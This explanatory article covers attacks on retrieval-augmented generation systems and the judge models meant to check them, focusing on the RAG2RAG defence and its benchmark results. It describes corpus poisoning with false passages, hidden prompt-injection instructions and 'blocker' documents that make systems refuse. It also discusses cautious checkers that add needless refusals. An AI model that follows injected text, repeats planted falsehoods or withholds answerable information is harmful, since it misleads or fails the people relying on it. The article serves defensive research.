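# Judge models that check retrieval-augmented answers, and how injected text or a poisoned trusted source can mislead them

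## Retrieval-augmented generation, its attackers and the models that check it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents from a collection and gives them to a language model before it answers a question. A language model on its own relies on its training data, which has gaps and ends at some date, and it sometimes invents facts. The fetched documents can supply newer or more specialised material without any retraining. Search engines that show AI summaries, chatbots built on Wikipedia and clinical question-answering tools all use RAG.

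Retrieval-augmented generation is vulnerable because anyone who can add a document to the collection may be able to change the answer. One response is to add a second language model that checks the documents, the answer or both. RAG2RAG, a defence presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, has a Detective that gathers evidence and a Judge that reasons about what the system may use and say. But a checking model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so its verdict is open to some of the same influences as the answer.

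### From question to answer

A RAG system has a knowledge base of documents, a retriever that selects from them, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Suppose a resident asks the assistant on a town's website when the municipal swimming pool closes on Sundays. The assistant's knowledge base holds the council's pages and reviews and comments from the public.

The retriever converts the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, using an encoder trained so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. It has already done the same for every passage in the knowledge base. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of attacks on such systems, the score of a passage T for a question Q is

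S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages and Sim is a measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Say k is three, and the three are the council's page of opening hours, a notice about holiday closures and a visitor's review. The software then pastes these passages, the question and a standing instruction to answer from the passages into a single prompt, and the generator writes that the pool closes at six.

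S does not measure whether a passage is true or who wrote it. The review was selected because it mentions the pool and Sundays. If the owner of a nearby private gym posts a review claiming that the pool no longer opens on Sundays, S scores that review the same way it scores the council's page. Once the review is among the three selected passages, the generator has two conflicting statements and no reliable way to tell which to prefer.

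Corpus poisoning means planting documents that the retriever will select and that will change the answer. It often requires only modest access. Zou and colleagues say that attackers can maliciously edit Wikipedia, publish fake news pages or host hostile websites, and that insiders with write access can add documents to a company's private collection. They also cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

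### What a planted document has to achieve

Later attacks are commonly compared with *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou first posted as a preprint in February 2024. Its attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, and can then add a few texts to the knowledge base but cannot read the rest of it or query the generator. In the harder of the paper's two settings, the attacker also cannot inspect or query the retriever.

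Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever must select the planted text, since a passage outside the top k never reaches the generator, and the text must lead the generator to the attacker's answer. For the second condition, they require the generator to produce that answer when the planted text is its only context, reasoning that the text is then more likely to have the same effect alongside legitimate passages. This is a reasonable rule of thumb but not a guarantee, because the generator may give a different answer when several other passages contradict the planted text.

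The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked questions on which the attacker gets the intended result. For a single planted document, and leaving aside wrong answers that the generator would have given anyway, the two conditions multiply:

ASR = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval).

A document that the retriever selects for 90% of the target questions, and that changes the answer in half of those cases, has an attack success rate (ASR) of 45%. A better retriever reduces how often the document is selected, while a model that inspects passages before the generator uses them has to reduce how often a selected document changes the answer.

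On Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, Zou and colleagues reached an ASR of 97% in the harder setting by planting five texts per question in a knowledge base of 2,681,468 clean texts. Five older attacks they ran for comparison stayed below 70%. The size of the collection gave little protection because a planted text only has to outrank the few passages closest to the question. When k is five, five planted texts can fill the entire context.

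The retrieval condition is not hard to meet in specialised fields either. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that retrievers for medical question answering were vulnerable across 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, query and targeted information.

More recent attacks need only one document per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 0.86 to 0.91 on Natural Questions, 0.74 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.61 to 0.63 on MS-MARCO, with 100 target questions from each dataset. I would not compare these figures with the 97% reported in *PoisonedRAG*.

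Lu and colleagues searched only 115 to 127 clean passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, whereas the original collections contain millions. The lowest rates came from the largest collection, but the question sets also differ in other ways. The four generators were small open models of roughly four to eight billion parameters. A language model also scored the results, and by default it was the same model that had written the planted documents. The experiments still establish that one well-made false document can be enough under favourable conditions.

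Zou and colleagues tried to stop the earlier attack with paraphrasing, which rewords text to disrupt the attack, and with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They judged both insufficient. Perplexity doesn't help because a fluent false sentence about opening hours is no more improbable, as language, than a true one.

### False statements, hidden instructions and refusals

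The gym owner's review presents a false statement as fact and contains no command. The generator gives a wrong answer because it is designed to answer from the passages. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted passage mentions that older cast lists name Greg Wise, then claims that newly found records show that Hugh Grant played the part. The attack exploits the fact that RAG systems exist partly to pick up changes in knowledge.

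The gym owner could instead hide a line in the review that tells the model to recommend the gym. This is prompt injection, in which the model obeys instructions in text that the system's designers meant it to treat as data. Zou and colleagues see two drawbacks for an attacker. An injected instruction doesn't by itself help get the document retrieved, and detectors in earlier studies caught such instructions with few false alarms.

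Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, count all poisoning of RAG systems as a form of indirect prompt injection, meaning injection through third-party material. Zou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues use the term more narrowly and exclude false statements. The narrower usage is more helpful for thinking about defences, because a filter that removed every hidden command would still leave the false closing day in place.

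An attacker may also want to stop the system from answering. Shafran and colleagues call this jamming. A single "blocker" document causes the system to reply that it lacks information or that answering would be unsafe. A business might use it to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. In their standard set-up, the retriever fetched five passages, so the blocker had to outweigh the other four. It was retrieved more than 97% of the time for its target question and never for unrelated ones. Some of their blockers used an injected instruction, but the method they developed did not, and it outperformed injection in many settings.

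Jamming is hard to notice because language models often decline questions, and a refusal contains no factual claim to check. Shafran and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on existing safety measures tended to be more vulnerable to jamming, which they attribute partly to those models' readiness to decline "unsafe" questions. Adding a cautious checker could therefore make jamming easier, because each new reason to withhold an answer is one more that a blocker might trigger.

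### Judge models and the single stream of tokens

A judge model is a language model that assesses text and returns a verdict. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, define it as a function

R = P_θ(X, C).

Here X is the text being assessed, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps worked examples), θ is the model's parameters and R is the verdict. The verdict may be a score or a label if X contains one text, a preference if it contains two, and a ranking if it contains more. In a RAG system, X might be a retrieved passage, or an answer together with its passages, and C might include an instruction to check whether the passages support the answer.

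The formula gives X and C separate places, but an ordinary language model has only one input, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the software joins the criteria and the text under assessment into that sequence. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers long used web forms to insert commands into database queries. Parameterised queries fixed this by passing the user's input to the database engine through a channel that it can never interpret as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In one of his examples, a recruiter uses what is in effect a judge model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides text in the CV that directs the model to approve it.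 If the model obeys, it treats text in X as part of C.

Developers use special tags to label parts of the input as system instructions, the user's message or outside material, and they train the model to give each its proper authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models still infer the source of a text largely from how it sounds, so outside material written like a user's request can gain a user's authority. They distinguish a model that recognises outside text as outside text, and would therefore ignore any command in it, from one that has only learned what common attacks look like. Only the first should withstand an unfamiliar attack. They think current defences mostly produce the second, because human testers and adaptive attacks (attacks designed with knowledge of the defence) still defeat models with near-perfect benchmark scores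 at rates approaching 100%.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned the missing boundary into a quantity. Let g(s, d) be a model's distribution of outputs for a task s and data d, and let x be a short extra request, the probe. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

where D measures how far apart two distributions are and E averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. The first term places the probe in the data, where the model should merely process it. The second places it in the instructions, where the model should carry it out. A model that simply joined its two inputs would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

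Nobody can compute D over all possible outputs, so Zverev and colleagues use a stand-in score. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a business report, and the probe is the question of what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. Among the probes a model answers when they are in the instructions, the score is the share it leaves unanswered when they are in the data. Across 9,160 items, no model they tested achieved high separation. Better prompts and fine-tuning either failed to help much or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the probes were harmless, which shows that the confusion does not depend on an attacker's skill.

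A change of architecture could make the boundary between instructions and data firmer. Ordinary models give a token the same input vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a fixed rotation to the vectors of data tokens, so the same word has a different vector in each role. This guarantees that the model receives information about each token's role, but how it uses that information still depends on training, and the software must first identify which text counts as data.

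### What a reasoning judge adds

A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before it gives its verdict. Because a language model produces each token from all the preceding ones, the analysis becomes part of the input to the verdict. For the swimming pool, the judge might write that two passages disagree, and that one comes from the council and the other from an anonymous reviewer, before choosing which to accept. A bare classifier outputs only a label, without first writing an analysis. Some evidence suggests that the extra step helps. Al Masoud and colleagues cite a review of healthcare uses in which judge models agreed well with clinicians on objective criteria, especially when the models had structured criteria and reasoned step by step.

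A written analysis also gives a human reviewer something to inspect, but it doesn't supply the judge with new facts. If the council's page wasn't in the top three, the judge may reason correctly from the gym owner's review and still reach the wrong conclusion. Injected text can also enter the analysis and affect the verdict through it.

### Matching, truth and permission

Al Masoud and colleagues list quality, safety and correctness among the things judge models assess. A stricter definition of "correct" is useful in a RAG system because people often treat three different jobs as one.

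A judge model's narrowest task is to check that an answer matches the retrieved documents. "The pool is closed on Sundays" passes if the retrieved passage is the gym owner's review saying so, and the false claim that Hugh Grant played Mr. Willoughby in *Sense and Sensibility* passes if a retrieved document makes it. Even a judge that does this task perfectly will approve a poisoned answer, because the attacker also supplied the document that supports it.

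Checking whether an answer is true differs from checking whether the retrieved passages support it, because a supported answer can be false and a true one can be unsupported. If the retriever had found nothing about Sundays, for example, the generator might still have written "six o'clock" from its training data, and the answer would have been true but unsupported. To assess truth, a judge needs facts from somewhere other than the suspect passages, whether from its own training, further searches or a collection it has reason to trust.

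Whether an answer is permissible depends on law, policy and ethics. Suppose the retriever returns a staff rota, and the assistant gives the resident the lifeguard's home telephone number. The answer is true and matches the document, but the assistant should not have given it. A wrong closing time breaks no content rule, so it falls outside what a safety classifier, or guardrail, checks for.

All of these checks can miss a jammed system. The response "I don't have enough information" makes no false claim about the pool and reveals nothing private. A matching check could catch it, but only if the judge also checks whether the passages contained an answer that the generator left out.

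Judging whether something is true or permitted requires a standard from outside the knowledge base. RAG2RAG gives its Judge a continuously updated collection of laws, textbooks and ethical texts to use as that standard. The Judge and this collection together become the system's root of trust, which means that the rest of the system depends on them to work correctly and does not check them.

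## RAG2RAG: how the Detective and the Judge work

In *Safe RAG by RAG*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present RAG2RAG, which adds a second, smaller RAG system that runs beside the main one and reasons about "what can and cannot be said". They designed it because they found earlier defences too narrow. Most handle one kind of attack, so an operator who wants broad protection has to stack several, and each one adds delay. Many also rely on proxies for danger, such as perplexity. In the designers' tests, RAG2RAG lowered the attack success rate under almost every attack they tried.

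### Two pipelines for one question

When the resident asks the town's assistant about the swimming pool, the question starts both pipelines at once. The main pipeline runs as usual, and its retriever may pick up planted documents.

In the second pipeline, the Detective searches the same knowledge base and the value source, U, which holds laws and regulations, educational books and texts on ethics. The Judge receives the question and the Detective's passages and writes an assessment. If the assessment includes a request for more evidence, the Detective searches again. Once an assessment includes no such request, it becomes the verdict, and the software passes it to the generator to guide the answer.

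The generator gets the verdict and the main retriever's passages, but not the Detective's. Liang and colleagues make this clear when they explain an experiment in which they removed parts of the system. A generator without its own retriever did worse than a Judge that wrote the answers itself, which they attribute to the Judge's access to what the Detective had found. So if the Detective finds the relevant law in U, the generator can use it only if the Judge writes it into the verdict.

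Conversely, the Judge may not see every passage that reaches the generator, because it assesses the Detective's passages and the Detective scores passages differently from the main retriever. For example, the main retriever could pass the gym owner's review to the generator while the Detective ranks it too low to pass to the Judge, so the Judge could not object to it. Liang and colleagues describe no step that compares the two lists of passages.

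### The Detective ranks passages by risk

The Detective is only a ranking model that takes a question and a passage and outputs a number. In their overview, Liang and colleagues say the Detective requests further evidence, but in their detailed description and worked example, these requests come from the Judge, the only one of the two that can write text.

The Detective started as bge-m3, an embedding model that Chen, Xiao and colleagues presented in *M3-Embedding* (2024). The model handles more than 100 languages and passages of up to 8,192 tokens, which suits a defence tested in both English and Chinese. In its basic mode, bge-m3 produces separate vectors for the question and the passage, like the retriever in the swimming pool example.

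An embedding model of this kind ranks passages by relevance. Liang and colleagues trained it to account for risk as well, using six types of passage. The table lists these types from highest to lowest priority, with the contents of each from their example question, "Can I have an abortion?"

| Priority | Type | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Con | Opposition to the action or claim in the question | Some countries prohibit non-medical institutions from performing abortions and may impose criminal penalties |
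| 2 | Warning | Risks, legal consequences or ethical concerns | Certain abortion medications have strong side effects |
| 3 | Neutral | Factual, legal or policy background that takes no side | Abortion laws vary widely around the world |
| 4 | Pro | Support for the action or claim | Home abortion is a good choice |
| 5 | Vague | Material on the topic with no concrete information | Abortion is a widely debated issue |
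| 6 | Irrelevant | Material unrelated to the question | Sex education in the Netherlands emphasises respect |

Objections come first because Liang and colleagues reason that a detective pays attention to signs of harm first. The order doesn't depend on which passages are true, and a passage's type can depend on the question's wording. If the resident asks whether the pool is open on Sundays, the gym owner's false review opposes the claim and counts as a con passage, while the council's page counts as pro. The labels swap if the resident asks whether the pool is closed on Sundays. The ranking can still help in both cases, as long as the Detective passes on enough passages for the Judge to detect the conflict.

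Training uses pairs of passages in which one should rank above the other. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L_Detective = Σ_{(i,j)∈P} max(0, f_θ(q, p_j) − f_θ(q, p_i) + γ).

Here q is the question, p_i is the passage that should rank higher and p_j is the one that should rank lower. P is the set of all such pairs, and Σ adds up their contributions. f_θ(q, p) is the score that the model, with parameters θ, gives passage p for question q. The margin γ (gamma) is the smallest gap the designers want between the two scores. Some pairs contain passages of different types, while others contain two passages of the same type, in which case the one closer in meaning to the question should rank higher.

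Suppose p_i is the warning about side effects, p_j is the passage that recommends home abortion, and the untrained model scores them 0.55 and 0.70. Liang and colleagues give no value for γ, so this example uses 0.2. The pair contributes 0.70 − 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.35 to the loss, and training changes θ to raise the warning's score and lower the recommendation's.

With scores of 0.65 and 0.60, the order is right, but the gap is only 0.05, so the pair still adds 0.15 to the loss. With scores of 0.75 and 0.50, the expression comes to −0.05, which the max function replaces with zero, so the pair has no effect on training. If the model met the margin on every pair, a con passage would outscore an irrelevant one by at least 5γ, since five steps separate them.

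The published description doesn't make clear how the Detective retrieves passages. Liang and colleagues call it a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and passage together and so must run again for every pair. That is usually too slow for searching a large collection, so developers mostly use cross-encoders to reorder a shortlist. But Liang and colleagues also say the Detective arranges evidence "in the embedding space" and retrieves the top K passages directly, which better fits bge-m3's separate vectors for questions and passages.

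The role of the passage types is also unclear. Liang and colleagues write that the system doesn't use them after training, yet in their worked example the Judge receives passages already sorted under headings such as "warning". Since a score doesn't include a passage's type, either another step adds the headings or the example is schematic.

### The Judge writes an assessment in three fields

The Judge is a version of Qwen-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters. Its output has three fields, and none of them is a score or a yes-or-no decision.

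The context risk field specifies which content in the evidence the generator should or should not use. The Judge marks misleading passages, or those with illegal implications, as "removed", and marks personal information as "protected". The reply risk field covers risks in the upcoming answer, and might warn against broad encouragement that has no medical or legal support. In the further retrieval plan, the Judge lists evidence that is still missing, and the Detective uses the list for its next search. The loop ends when this field contains "NA". Liang and colleagues do not give a maximum number of rounds.

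To train the Judge, they first had a stronger model, ChatGPT-4o, do the same job. Its prompts included a few examples that people had annotated by hand. Qwen-7B then learned to reproduce ChatGPT-4o's outputs, a method known as distillation, because running the larger model on every question would cost more and take longer. The loss is

L_Judge = −log P_θ(y | q, E),

where y is the full text of ChatGPT-4o's output, E is the set of passages from the Detective, and P_θ is the probability that the smaller model gives to that text. Written out token by token, the same loss is

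L_Judge = −Σ_t log P_θ(y_t | y_<t, q, E),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. If the smaller model gives ChatGPT-4o's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11.

The formula rewards imitating ChatGPT-4o's verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. It also gives every token equal weight, so the word "removed" counts no more than a comma, even though getting that word wrong could change what the generator does with a planted passage.

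Liang and colleagues took this training objective from *Generate-then-Ground in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which used it to teach a small model to correct its answers against retrieved documents. Across three sets of questions, the trained model was on average 3.35 percentage points more accurate than the same model with prompting alone. But Shi and colleagues had 45,710 training examples, each written by a stronger model that had the document containing the right answer. Liang and colleagues mention no equivalent source of right answers for the Judge, and it's harder to imagine one for a question about what a system may properly say.

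### Training data from 150 questions

All of RAG2RAG's training data is built from 150 questions on toxicity, meaning harmful or offensive content. Each question came with benign documents with safe and helpful context, and malicious ones with unsafe, misleading or unethical content. ChatGPT-4o used both kinds of documents to write passages of the six types. For the Judge's training set, the trained Detective retrieved evidence for the same questions, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the assessments.

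Nobody labelled the passage types by hand. Liang and colleagues justify this by saying that the Detective only has to learn a relative order, and that the passages derive from documents already known to be benign or malicious. That seems reasonable for the ordering. A small number of questions can also produce many pairs. With five passages of each type, one question would give 375 pairs of different types, and 150 questions would give 56,250, though Liang and colleagues don't report the actual number. The pairs would still cover only 150 questions, in a single model's prose style.

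The origin of the questions is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues call the set RobustRAG-Tox150 and credit it to *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a defence called RobustRAG. Its introduction lists tests on RealtimeQA, Natural Questions and a biography-writing task, none of which is a toxicity dataset. The origin matters for judging how far the training might carry over. A false closing time for a swimming pool is not toxic, so the Judge would have to apply its training on sensitive questions to an ordinary factual dispute.

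### The historical knowledge H and the live source U

RAG2RAG has two sources of values. The Detective searches the first, U, whenever a question arrives. Liang and colleagues call the second H, for historical value-based knowledge, and write that the Judge was trained on it to gain a common-sense understanding of what a system may say. What the Judge learned from H is stored in its parameters.

The two differ most when the law changes. If a country passes a new abortion law, the operator can add it to U, and the Detective can retrieve it for the next question without retraining. A Judge that had learned the old law from H would retain it until someone retrained the model. Liang and colleagues expect H to matter less for unfamiliar or ambiguous questions, where the Judge should compare and verify the evidence it receives. They give no rule for a conflict between H and U, so the result would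 depend on how much Qwen-7B relies on text in its input over what it learned in training.

They also don't describe what H contains. H doesn't appear in either loss function or in their account of the training sets. It could be a separate body of texts or a name for the value judgements in ChatGPT-4o's outputs.

The Detective's scoring does not account for U's trusted status. The function f_θ(q, p) takes only the question and the text of the passage, so a genuine statute in U and an identically worded passage in the open knowledge base get the same score. The passages in the worked example carry no source labels either, so the Judge would have to infer from the wording which ones deserve trust.

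Even an accurate U would be of little help with the swimming pool, because laws and textbooks don't contain a town's Sunday opening hours.

### The abortion question in two rounds

Liang and colleagues illustrate the process with the question "Can I have an abortion?" In the first round, the Detective supplies con, warning, neutral and pro passages. The Judge marks the claim that home abortion is a good choice as misleading and requires its removal. Under reply risk, it writes that the response should avoid explicit advice and encouraging language. It also requests further retrieval on the legal position by region and general background information about the user.

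In the second round, the Detective returns a passage about bodily rights in China and an item that gives the user's nationality as Chinese. The Judge repeats that the home abortion passage must go, marks the nationality as protected and leaves the reply risk unchanged. Its retrieval plan is now "NA", so this assessment is the verdict. (In the published diagram both rounds carry the label "Iteration 1", presumably by mistake.)

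The second round makes the evidence more useful, because whether a person can have an abortion depends on where they are. But the personal information that the Judge marks as protected is in the evidence only because the Judge asked for it a round earlier. Liang and colleagues don't explain where the Detective found the user's nationality, which one wouldn't expect to find in a collection of laws or a public knowledge base. Nationality also doesn't always show which law applies, since a Chinese citizen may live outside China.

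The example ends with the verdict and doesn't show the generator's answer. A good answer would presumably explain the law in China, mention medical risks and suggest professional care, without repeating the home abortion claim.

### Advice to the generator, and what blocking would require

In the design Liang and colleagues specify, the Judge's verdict is only advice to the generator, although at one point they describe the Judge as deciding whether it is appropriate to proceed with a response, which suggests that it can stop one. They call the verdict an "auxiliary signal", the Judge's output has no field for refusing an answer, and no step withholds one. A generator that ignores the verdict can still repeat the planted claim.

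Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, define the two approaches formally. Let x be the user's query, f the model that answers and g the model that checks. A blocking checker lets f answer if it labels the query safe. Otherwise the software replaces the answer with a fixed refusal:

y = f(x) if g(x) = safe, and y = Reject(g(x)) if not.

An advisory checker returns a label c and an explanation e, and the software puts both in front of the query:

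y = f([c; e] ‖ x),

where ‖ joins two pieces of text. In the advisory version f always writes the answer. RAG2RAG follows this pattern, except that its checker also reads documents.

The main argument for treating a judge's verdict as advice, rather than using it to block queries, is that false alarms do less harm. On a test set of 8,774 queries, Huang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, correctly labelled 96.09% of the harmful queries but only 57.08% of the harmless ones. Blocking every query it labelled harmful would have meant refusing more than four in ten harmless queries. If the label had only been passed on as a warning, the answering model could still have helped with them.

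But advice can also make answers worse. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer queries containing noise such as typing errors, with and without notes from a checker. Answers written with notes from their own trained adviser won 63.11% of comparisons against the originals and lost 34.29%. With notes from GPT-4o, a stronger general model, the new answers won only 39.48% and lost 59.08%. These tests didn't involve planted documents, but they show that a capable checker doesn't always give useful advice.

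*EviACT* (2026) directly compares advisory and enforced checks in another field, automatic software repair. The experiment ran the same checks, such as whether a patch applies and builds, in two ways on 300 bugs. When the results were only feedback in the model's context, the system fixed 72.7% of the bugs on average. When a failed check stopped the process from moving on, it fixed 81.0%. By majority vote over three runs, 42 bugs were fixed only by the enforced version, but 11 were fixed only by the advisory one. We can infer little about RAG2RAG from the size of the gain, because a compiler's report is far more dependable than the Judge's opinion of a web page. The result does suggest that a model may fail to act on correct feedback.

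A blocking version of RAG2RAG would need more than a refusal field. The Judge's decisions about evidence would be the easiest part of the verdict to enforce. If the Judge marked the gym owner's review as removed, ordinary software could delete it from the prompt before the generator ran, so the generator would not see the review's claim and could not repeat it. For this to work, the Judge would have to assess the main retriever's passages as well as the Detective's.

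Enforcing the reply risk field would require another check after the generator finishes. The published Judge reads the question and the evidence but not the finished answer, so it can't check whether the generator followed its advice. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails* describes output checks that run on a finished answer and halt the process if they detect a problem.

Blocking would also settle a question of timing that Liang and colleagues leave open. They write that the two pipelines run in parallel without noticeable delay, but not whether the generator waits for the verdict. If it does, and n is the number of rounds, the total time is roughly

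T = max(t_retriever, n × (t_Detective + t_Judge)) + t_generator.

If the generator waits for the verdict, only the main retriever's work overlaps with the checking, and every extra round can delay the answer. If it doesn't wait, the software has to interrupt or replace an answer in progress. Huang and colleagues propose interrupting or replacing answers this way for their adviser, which needs less than 5% of the answering model's time and so usually finishes early. But the Judge writes a structured analysis, sometimes more than once, so a short answer about opening hours could be complete before the verdict arrives, and a blocking system would have to hold it back.

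Finally, the operator would have to decide what happens if no verdict arrives, which is possible because the loop has no stated limit. For sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends failing closed, which means refusing the action if the review times out. A town's assistant that failed closed would leave the resident without an opening time whenever the Judge kept requesting evidence. An attacker might try to cause this, as with the blocker documents that Shafran and colleagues studied. If the assistant failed open, the resident would get an answer that the Judge had not finished reviewing.

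## What the RAG2RAG experiments measured

Liang and colleagues tested RAG2RAG and seven other defences against 17 poisoning attacks, 13 in English and four in Chinese. They ran each test five times and reported the averages. On the English attacks, RAG2RAG's attack success rate was never higher than that of six of the other defences, and its average tied with that of the seventh, TrustRAG. But the experiments didn't include an attack on the Judge, and some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other.

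### The English benchmark and the rival defences

The English attacks come from RAG Security Bench (RSB). *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduced RSB so that researchers could compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. Seven of its attacks are meant to make the system give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Three are meant to make it refuse a chosen question, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase.

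For each of the three aims, Zhang and colleagues selected 100 questions to which the unattacked system didn't already give the attacker's answer. The retriever fetched five passages, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. It also judged whether each answer matched the correct one (accuracy) or the attacker's (ASR).

Liang and colleagues took the RSB scores for the seven rival defences from Zhang and colleagues instead of rerunning the tests. These scores are for Natural Questions, one of the benchmark's 15 datasets. Reusing them is reasonable, but the comparison is only fair if RAG2RAG ran with the same questions, retriever and generator. Liang and colleagues don't name the generator used for their main results.

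Two of the other methods are filters, one based on perplexity and one on the length of a passage's vector. Paraphrasing rewords the question before retrieval. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG have the model reason about the passages, and RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage and then combines the answers.

The closest competitor, TrustRAG (Zhou, Lee and colleagues), first sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a cluster whose members are too alike, because texts planted for the same question tend to resemble each other. The language model then writes down relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever source it judges more reliable. TrustRAG therefore has a judging step, as RAG2RAG does, but no equivalent of RAG2RAG's value source.

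### Injected commands and false statements

The table shows seven of the 13 attacks and the average over all 13. "White-box" means the attacker can read the retriever's parameters, and "black-box" means they can't.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, RAG2RAG | ASR, TrustRAG | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, RAG2RAG | Accuracy, TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
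| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Prompt injection, white-box | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Jamming by instruction | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| AgentPoison (trigger phrase) | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Phantom (trigger phrase) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
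| Average of all 13 | 0.70 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

RAG2RAG stopped both prompt injection attacks completely. It did less well against PoisonedRAG, which plants passages that make a false claim but contain no command. Each defence's 13 attack success rates add up to 0.35, but 0.33 of RAG2RAG's total comes from the two PoisonedRAG rows. In the swimming pool example, RAG2RAG would be better at handling a hidden line that tells the assistant to recommend the gym than a false claim about Sunday closing.

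RAG2RAG was effective against some false statements. It cut the success rate of AGGD, a variant of white-box PoisonedRAG with a more efficient way of getting its texts retrieved, from 0.51 to 0.01. Zhang and colleagues found that AGGD's texts appeared among the retrieved passages less consistently than PoisonedRAG's. The Judge may have been able to compare AGGD's texts with the genuine passages that remained, but Liang and colleagues don't examine the difference.

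RAG2RAG's clearest advantage over TrustRAG is its accuracy, at 0.81 against 0.73. Users can still get wrong answers when the attack success rate is zero. Under black-box prompt injection, 29 of 100 questions received an answer that was neither correct nor the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.82 on questions of this kind with no attack or defence, so about 18 of the 100 would have been answered incorrectly anyway.

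The gap is similar for jamming by instruction, where the attacker wants the reply "I don't know". RAG2RAG's accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the unattacked system. The scorer counted none of the other 18 answers as the attacker's reply, so they were either false or refusals in different words. The published scores don't separate the two. A defence that adds caution could plausibly cause such refusals itself.

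Using only 100 questions also limits the precision of the results. Five runs reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but they don't add new questions. An attack with a true success rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of no successes in 100 questions, so a result of 0.00 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.09 to 0.23.

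### How demanding the English tests were

RSB used a fairly weak version of the attack that RAG2RAG handled worst. Without a defence, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions in RSB, compared with the 97% Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of models. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the planted texts, partly because an experiment cost about $10, against $390 with GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini often failed to write an effective text within the allowed attempts. When GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, success rates were about 20 percent higher. Better planted texts would probably have raised RAG2RAG's 0.15 as well.

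Language models also often know the answers to the questions in Natural Questions already. Zhou and colleagues found that three models answered 70% to 76% of their sample correctly without any documents. A defence can then reject a false claim because the model remembers the truth, which would not help with facts the model hasn't learned, such as the Sunday hours of a small town's pool.

Zhou and colleagues also tried RAMDocs, a dataset of conflicting and noisy documents, on which a model without documents answered only 5.8% of questions correctly. An undefended RAG system reached 32.6% and TrustRAG 39.6%, a much smaller improvement than on the usual datasets. The RSB results don't show how much RAG2RAG depends on the same kind of memory.

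The defence was trained on questions about toxicity but still worked on ordinary factual ones, which is somewhat reassuring about its training. It's less clear that the training is why it worked, because Liang and colleagues didn't test an untrained Qwen-7B in the same role.

Enough correct material can also protect a system that has no defence. When Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per target question to the Natural Questions collection, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 0.62 to 0.11. With 30 texts, it fell to 0.03. They had placed the target question at the start of every added text, which made these texts unusually easy to retrieve, so an operator who can't predict the attacker's question would benefit less. Even so, RAG2RAG's advantage may be smaller in a collection where many documents already give the right answer.

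### The Chinese tests

The Chinese attacks come from SafeRAG, a benchmark covering politics, finance, technology, culture and military affairs. Several of RAG2RAG's designers also helped create SafeRAG. Its scores are ASR and F1. F1 replaces accuracy and also runs from 0 to 1.

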